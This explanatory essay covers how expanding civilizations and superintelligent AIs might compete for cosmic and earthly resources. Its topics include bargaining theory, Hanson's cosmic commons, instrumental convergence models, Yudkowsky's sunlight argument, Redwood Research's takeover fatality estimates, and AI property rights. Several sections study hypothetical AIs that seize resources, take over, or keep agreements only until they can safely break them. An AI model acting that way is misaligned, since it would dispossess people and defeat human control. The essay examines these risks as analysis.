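Parties with linear values can gain far more if they share a goal. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each cares most about a private project, such as simulating copies of themselves, and a thousandth as much about something everyone values, such as new civilizations of happy people. If a galaxy used for the common goal is worth 1 to each person, a galaxy used for a private project is worth 1,000 to its owner and nothing to anyone else. Each person gets 1,000 if everyone pursues their private project, but a million if everyone contributes to the common goal. The same number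 of galaxies then gives everyone a thousand times as much of what they value.

But each person would do slightly better by keeping their galaxy for a private project while everyone else contributed, which would get them 1,000 + 999,999, or 1,000,999. If everyone reasoned this way, each would get only 1,000. Governments solve this problem with taxes. Forethought had hoped that superintelligent AI could solve it with voluntary contracts, but found this surprisingly difficult, partly because people might change their own values to avoid contributing.

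### Why bargains fail

If a peaceful split is always better for both sides than war, it is puzzling that rational parties ever fight. Fearon found two main explanations, and neither requires the prize to be too small to share.

One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. In the war over 100 units, suppose A and B each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning. Each expects 56 units from fighting, and no division of 100 units gives both of them 56. They could compare what they know and agree on the true odds, but revealing a real advantage can destroy it. Each also has a reason to bluff to get a better deal, so neither can believe the other.

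Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. But Russia would not have believed Japanese boasts about Japan's army, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

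The other explanation is that one side can't bind itself to keep a promise. This can happen when striking first brings a large advantage. If the first attacker in the war over 100 units wins 65 percent of the time, each side can expect 52 units from a surprise attack. Both would still prefer an even split to a war, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split.

A similar problem arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but A will soon have a 90 percent chance of winning. B can expect 40 units from fighting now. A would gladly promise B 45 units forever to avoid that war. But once A is stronger, B will have to accept any share above 8 units, so A can demand nearly everything. B can foresee this, so it may attack while it still has an even chance to avoid having to accept such a small share later, even if A would never attack.

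In Fearon's model, the two sides divide a resource again in every period. A's chance of winning a war rises from p₁ now to p₂ in the next period and then stays there. B gives each period δ times the weight of the one before, where δ is less than 1, and a war costs B a single loss of c. Unless A can bind itself, B attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

A patient party has a δ close to 1, which makes the right-hand side tiny. It therefore has more reason to fight over a shift in power, because it would suffer the war's damage only once but would otherwise lose bargaining power forever. Powell (2006) likewise found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

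The rising side can sometimes prevent this by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains so that the rivals would have less reason to attack.

Energy can be a source of strength, so taking even unused units can harm others. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a country or company that took resources in space first could turn a temporary lead in technology into lasting dominance, without fighting anyone or taking anything others already had. The others would hold as many units as before but have far less bargaining power. The paper recommends making international agreements early, while no one is far enough ahead to ignore them.

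*Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could also help directly by making contracts unbreakable, which would remove the second of Fearon's obstacles. But a party that can bind itself to keep a promise may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, hands over resources. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she spends resources making the world worse for him. The number of units is the same as if she had spent them on something useful, but their value is much lower.

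### Burning the cosmic commons

Competitors can also use up the resources they are competing for before anyone enjoys them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. The settlers at a star gather resources for a while, then launch ships towards other stars, and many of the ships are lost on the way.

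Hanson found that when colonies compete to reach new stars first, on average only one ship from each frontier colony survives to found another, though the colony might have turned its star's most accessible resources into a trillion ships. If more than one survived on average, the number of frontier colonies would grow, and some colonies could give up part of that growth to launch a little earlier or send their ships a little faster. Fewer of their ships would survive, but those ships would reach the next stars first. Over many generations, the only settlers left at the frontier would be those who had given up all their growth for speed.

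If the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year and one plain ship in a trillion survives the trip, making ships twice as resistant to damage would raise that to one in a million. Settlers would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher ship.

The race also leaves many resources unused. Frontier settlers would ignore any resource that took too long to exploit, such as most of a star's light or mass, because they would lose their place at the front if they waited. Hanson compared the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Each settler gains by moving faster than its neighbours, but together they get far less from the stars than they could have.

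This outcome depends on nobody owning unsettled stars and on there being enough generations for the fastest settlers to take over. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial period. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to fly directly to other galaxies would involve few generations, but *Space races* points out that they didn't design it for maximum speed, so competition might still lead settlers to a more wasteful plan.

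### Would expanding civilizations meet?

If other civilizations are also expanding, Earth's descendants will eventually meet them. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated when this would happen in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They used the term "grabby" for civilizations that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and stop other advanced life from arising there.

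Hanson and colleagues started from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. Evolution probably had to pass through several very unlikely steps to produce a technological species. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all on a planet by time T rises as Tⁿ. With six steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues proposed that grabby civilizations set a deadline, because once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space.

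"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" models "grabby" civilizations, which expand and visibly change the regions they control. It treats humanity's date of arrival as typical for a civilization that might become grabby. It also infers that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. A civilization moving at nearly light speed arrives soon after its light does, but if expansion were slower, astronomers would probably see huge altered regions in the sky. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

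Ord put 20 billion galaxies within reach of a civilization with no rivals. Neighbouring civilizations would reduce that number by a factor of between about 700 and 200,000, to between roughly 30 million and 100,000 galaxies. Even the lowest figure is about ten trillion stars, if galaxies average 100 million stars each, as Hanson and colleagues assume.

A civilization with neighbours would also lose more by delaying. Suppose two civilizations expand towards each other at the same speed and would meet in a billion years. If one starts a million years late, the border moves towards it by half the distance that civilization would have covered in that time. With neighbours on every side, it would lose about 0.15 percent of its volume, compared with the 0.02 percent lost to the expansion of space. Galaxies near the border would go to whoever arrived first, so that part of the race would be zero-sum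 in galaxies, though not necessarily in value.

Hanson and colleagues left open whether civilizations would fight when they met or keep peaceful borders. Fearon's account suggests reasons for both. Because the two sides would have developed separately, they might badly misjudge each other's strength. But if both had already reached the limits of technology, neither would be growing rapidly stronger, so each would have less reason to attack early.

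The estimates are uncertain. Human earliness is much less puzzling if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, and the number of unlikely steps comes from the history of one planet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without visibly changing the regions they occupy. If so, the empty-looking sky would reveal little about how fast they travel. But similar models by the physicist S. Jay Olson, which *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reviews, also place expanding civilizations around a billion light-years away.

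### When the contest is zero-sum

Premise 5 requires much more than a fixed total. Every unit must already be in use, or one party could gain by using the idle ones. The parties must place the same relative value on each unit, or they could trade. Their wants must have no limit, or a satisfied party could give up units without losing anything. And nothing they do can change what the units are worth, which rules out better designs, joint projects, threats and destructive wars.

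The parties' interests can conflict even if their values aren't linear in resources. If each party's value is the base-2 logarithm of its holding, and A's holding rises from 50 units to 75 while B's falls from 50 to 25, A gains about 0.6 and B loses 1. These don't cancel, so the contest isn't strictly zero-sum, but A can still gain only if B loses.

If two machines each wanted as much energy as possible and had already divided up all 100 units within reach, they could still lose 20 of those units by going to war. They would therefore have a reason to make peace.

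That reason no longer applies if each machine cares only about its share of the total. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so the contest is zero-sum even while the total is growing. War also destroys nothing that such machines care about. If it destroys 20 units of energy and the winner takes the other 80, the winner's share is still 100 percent. With even odds, each machine expects a 50 percent share whether they fight or divide the energy equally, so Fearon's range of bargains that both prefer to war is empty.

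## What would competition for resources mean for humans?

Two superintelligent AIs might peacefully agree to divide the reachable galaxies between themselves and leave people out. How people fare depends on whether a superintelligence has a use for the land, sunlight and matter they live on, and whether it would gain more by taking these than by trading for them or leaving them alone.

### Why different goals require the same resources

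*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot built only to win chess games. More computing power would help it find better moves, and money would pay for chess tutors, so the robot has a reason to acquire both and to waste less of what it already has. If theft is the easiest way to get them, nothing in its goal counts against stealing. A robot built to prove theorems would have the same reasons to acquire resources. Omohundro's earlier *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) listed space, time, free energy and matter as the resources that help with almost any goal. He called the tendency to acquire them a "drive", meaning that a system will act on it unless something in its goals opposes it.

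*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this argument into a mathematical model. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and at each step an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. When the agent stops, it gives the final state sᵢ of each region a score, Uᵢ(sᵢ), and adds up the scores. It follows the plan with the highest total.

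Suppose people live in region h, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Let u be the best score it can get elsewhere without taking anything from h. Suppose also that some activity in h produces more resources than it uses, as solar panels can produce more energy than it took to make them. If the surplus would let the agent score more than u elsewhere, then every best plan takes resources from h. If the agent does care about h, but the state of h can change its score by at most Δ, the result still holds whenever the surplus would let the agent score more than u + Δ elsewhere.

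Their example is a universe of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit between 0 and 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible outside h. Suppose h has four bits, and the agent's own region has four bits that are all 0. Using only its own bits, the agent can burn two and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the four bits in h, it can flip all of its own and score 4. An agent that also wanted 1s in h would flip or burn nearly every 0 there, whatever pattern the inhabitants preferred.

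The general theorem is weaker than this example. It guarantees that the agent takes something from h, but not that it takes everything. It also assumes that the agent knows what each action will do and always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. And the model allows trade, since the agent will trade with the people in h if that brings in more than force would.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it at any cost. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AIs would want power strongly enough, and care little enough about the consequences, to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad asked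 the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds.

That answer is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would act. But the objection is compatible with the model, because if Δ is large enough, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent takes anything from h. Even then, the agent might reshape h to suit its own preferences, as in the universe of bits, unless it cared about what the people there wanted. The disagreement is about how much future AIs will care about what people want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise found some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thought the idea might not predict much, partly because an agent's options can't always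 be ranked by how much power they bring.

### Could an AI have enough?

An AI that wanted only a limited amount of resources might leave plenty for everyone else. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which the strong take what the weak have. In this model, an AI ends up with everything if it is stronger than every person and would still benefit from more resources when it already had nearly all of them. If it had no use for more than 60 of 100 units, it would leave the other 40.

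An AI with a modest goal might still use a lot of resources. Gans repeats Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be certain of its count, so it might keep using resources to check. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an AI satisfied with a "good enough" result might build a second AI that isn't satisfied with one, because building it would also achieve a good enough result.

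Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds a commercial reason. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one, the company would call it a failure and build another. And an AI with a hundred different wants would have a use for every star if even one of those wants could never be fully satisfied.

Gans also gave a reason why an AI might not seize power. To gain power over people, an AI whose goal was to make paperclips might have to build another AI that specialized in gaining power. The second AI would keep whatever it seized, leaving nothing for paperclips, so the first would have a good reason not to build it. But Gans assumed that an AI can improve only by creating other AIs with goals of their own. His argument would not apply to an AI that could improve itself directly or make its creations share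 its goals.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would need a reason to leave the Earth its sunlight, because doing so would leave the AI slightly less energy for its own goals. He was answering some people who want faster AI development and argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, but Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

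The comparison refutes the claim that abundance alone protects people, but it doesn't rule out an AI that cares about them. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, so an AI with even a very small preference for human survival might spare people.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates about an 85 percent chance that AIs that seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward them. Preserving the Earth would probably reduce their long-run resources by less than a billionth, mostly by delaying their expansion. Ord's figures support this, since a year's delay puts only about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range. The Sun hardly matters in the long run, because it is one of at least 4 × 10²⁰ stars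 within reach.

But the sun is the first star an AI would have, and several AIs racing one another might be unwilling to wait even a month. An AI that cared only slightly about people might also keep them in shelters, or as computer copies, while it destroyed the natural world outside. And it might kill many people while taking over. Given these risks, Redwood Research's rough guess is that if AIs with goals their developers never intended took over, about half of humanity would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. One commenter put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

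### How collectors would shade the Earth

Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm would block the Earth's sunlight, because it would surround the Sun at Mercury's distance, well inside the Earth's orbit, with enough collectors to cover the whole sphere. On their timetable, most of the light would disappear during the last few years of a 31-year project. The Earth would still receive infrared from the collectors' waste heat, but plants can't live on it.

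The AI could leave a gap for the Earth's light, but the gap would have to be much larger than Yudkowsky's fraction suggests, because the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. Light from the whole disc reaches the Earth in a narrowing cone, which is still about 860,000 kilometres wide at Mercury's distance. A gap of that width takes up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, some 30,000 times Yudkowsky's fraction. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be $2.3 million instead of $77. However, most of the light passing through the gap would miss the Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it, which would bring the Arnault figure back down towards $77.

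The gap would also have to follow the Earth around the Sun. Collectors at Mercury's distance complete about four orbits a year, so each one would have to turn edge-on or steer aside whenever it crossed the gap. Orbiting collectors couldn't leave a permanent empty band in the plane of the Earth's orbit, because each would cross that plane twice per orbit. Collectors could avoid crossing it only by hovering on the pressure of sunlight, and Armstrong and Sandberg's are more than 2,000 times too heavy for that.

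A sparse swarm of solar collectors would not need a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth. If the collectors were evenly spread and covered 1 percent of a sphere around the Sun, they would dim the Earth's sunlight by about 1 percent and intercept 200 billion times as much energy as people use.

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, considered putting solar panels beyond the Earth's orbit. The panels would absorb sunlight and radiate some of the heat back inwards, warming the Earth without ever shading it. Thompson, in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, reports that the large spheres in the study would raise the Earth's temperature by 140 °C. As a compromise, Peters proposed a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. According to pv magazine, its panels would cover 22 percent of a full sphere's surface. It would need 1.3 ×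 10²³ kilograms of silicon, turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C.

That is about 800 billion times human energy use. But Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would supply about eight times as much with only slightly more material, so an AI that wanted as much energy as possible would prefer to build closer in. Steering the swarm's collectors to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would give up far less energy than building farther out, but the Earth would then depend on someone maintaining the steering for as long as the swarm existed.

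### Why trade doesn't guarantee a living

Perhaps people could earn their sunlight by working for the AI. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, a principle called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, those totals fall to 25 and 45 hours.

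This shows that trade is better than isolation, but not that it is better than taking Sylvania's land. It also assumes that Sylvania's workers can live on what they earn. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts as well as before, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their feed.

The same could happen to people if they had to compete with machines for land. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. A person's body uses about 100 watts, or 8.6 million joules a day. If crops turn a thousandth of the light into food, feeding one person takes about 860 square metres. Solar panels that turned 20 percent of the light into electricity would produce 20 kilowatts on the same land. To outbid an AI for it, a person would have to do more valuable work than the AI could do with 20 kilowatts, which is 200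 times the power the person's body uses.

A simple model shows who would gain and lose. Suppose an economy's output is √(N × T), where N is the number of workers, human or machine, and T is the supply of land and energy. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and owners earn, for each unit of land and energy, what one more unit would add. The economy has 100 people, and each machine can do exactly what a person can.

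| | Workers | Land and energy | Output | Wage per worker | Rent per unit of land and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With 9,900 machines | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 |
| With machines and new supplies | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the machines arrive, output rises tenfold, but people's total wages fall from 50 to 5. If the 100 people own all the land and energy, their total income still rises, from 100 to 505. If they own none of it, their income falls by nine tenths.

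Better technology wouldn't necessarily protect people who own nothing. If it multiplied output by 20, the wage would rise from 0.05 to 1, twice its level before the machines. But the rent on a unit of land would rise from 5 to 100, so a worker could still rent only a hundredth of a unit, compared with a whole unit before the machines. People who need land to grow food could go hungry while the economy grew quickly, unless the new technology also let them grow food on much less land.

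In the last row, the supply of land and energy grows as fast as the number of workers, and wages recover. An AI that drew its energy from space could therefore relieve the pressure on wages. But the model treats all land and energy as interchangeable, and a solar collector near Mercury can't replace a farm unless people can turn its power into food.

### Property rights for AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people could make peace more attractive by giving AIs legal rights. In their model, people and AIs with conflicting goals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies already can. Only protecting AIs from needless harm would make little difference. With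 the rights they propose, an AI could keep what it earned and make people honour their agreements, so it could profit from trade year after year and would lose those profits in a war.

Suppose an AI could gain 20 units once by attacking, or 3 units a year by trading. If it expects trade to last at least seven years and values later gains as much as early ones, it gains more by trading.

Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to offer even if AI did every job better. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and which never has enough computer chips. It could use a chip to control a repair robot, but it would find more primes by using every chip to search and paying people to maintain its servers. In return, it might give them a vaccine that was easy for it to design and extremely valuable to them. They also point out that when machines make most goods cheaper,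 people spend a larger share of their income on whatever machines can't do.

Critics replied that an AI could make more chips and robots, so the shortage that makes human workers useful might not last. If the gains from trade fell from 3 units a year to 0.1, they would take 200 years to match a one-time gain of 20 units. Property rights also protect people only while someone can enforce them. An AI that was growing stronger might keep its agreements until it could safely break them, the same commitment problem Fearon described between states.

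Salib accepted that people might be doomed if covering the Earth in solar panels were by far the cheapest way for AIs to get more power, but he thought they might be fine if fusion reactors in space cost almost as little. He also accepted that AIs might end up owning almost everything, and he compared people's position to that of South Korea, which grew rich by trading with much larger economies. The comparison shows that a small share can be worth a great deal, but South Korea didn't have to compete with its trading partners for its own farmland.

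### Surviving on a tiny share

Even a comfortable life under AI rule could be a great loss. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov thinks AIs might keep humanity alive out of slight goodwill, much as people probably wouldn't want a civilization of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it took few resources and was safe. A superintelligence would have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals. But people would have only a tiny part of the reachable universe's resources, forever. Because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing, no human mind with such a small share could ever grow to match the most powerful AIs. In the very distant future, when energy ran short everywhere, people would have much less in reserve.

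Nesov therefore argues against rushing to build superintelligence. Humanity might get a small share of the universe from AIs within ten years, or far more by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years, until it knew how to build superintelligence safely. This assumes that people could survive the wait and keep everyone from building superintelligence sooner. Nesov replies that a world able to enforce such a pause could probably handle the other dangers it faced, since people cause almost all of them.

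The size of the loss would depend on how value rises with resources. The Sun's whole output is about 44 doublings above present human energy use. All the stars within reach would add about 68 more doublings, if each were as bright as the Sun. If someone gains equally from each doubling, the Sun alone would give them about two fifths of the possible benefit, and only the sunlight that reaches the Earth would give them about an eighth. Even the whole Sun would be a negligible part of the total for someone who values each unit of energy equally.

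*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) says that an AI could keep humans alive the way people keep giant pandas, and that this would still be an existential catastrophe if the rest of the future were nearly worthless. It also describes a future most people would consider wonderful, with a hundred billion happy, free people and a healthy natural world. At today's energy use per person, they would need less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. A tiny share of the universe's accessible resources could therefore support an excellent life for everyone, as long as people were free to run their own lives. People who depended on the goodwill of AIs would have no way to get their share back if that goodwill ran out.

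### Earth in the coming decades

The vast resources in space would not resolve a dispute over farmland or electricity in the next few decades. An AI without industry in space would have to use what it could reach, and the Earth's surface already has sunlight, fuel and factories. It could therefore compete with people for the same power stations, even if the resources it might eventually reach were almost unlimited.

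Waste heat could also bring AI into conflict with people long before anyone built a Dyson swarm. If machines on the Earth released heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, they would warm it by roughly 0.7 °C. That much heat is about 60 times human energy use in 2025. Energy use would reach that level in about 30 years if it grew 15 percent a year, and in about 140 years if it grew 3 percent. The estimate applies to energy from fuels, fusion or power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

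Living matter would be a useful source of fuel for an AI only for a short time. The AI might gain a great deal by burning forests before it left the Earth, but it would gain almost nothing once it had collectors around the Sun. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the chemical energy in plants and other living matter at around 100 million joules per square metre of land, equal to about ten days of sunlight. Burning all of it would release about 1.5 × 10²² joules, enough to cover human energy use for 25 years. The Sun gives off that much energy in 40 millionths of a second.

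If industry moves into space, the pressure on Earth's own energy should ease, although collectors near the Sun could then reduce the sunlight reaching Earth. People have more bargaining power before that move, while AIs still depend on human workers, power stations and courts. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests using this time to temporarily ban the settlement and ownership of space resources, so that nobody divides them up too early. The ban would hardly reduce the total resources eventually available from space, but it wouldn't help people who couldn't afford food or electricity in the meantime.
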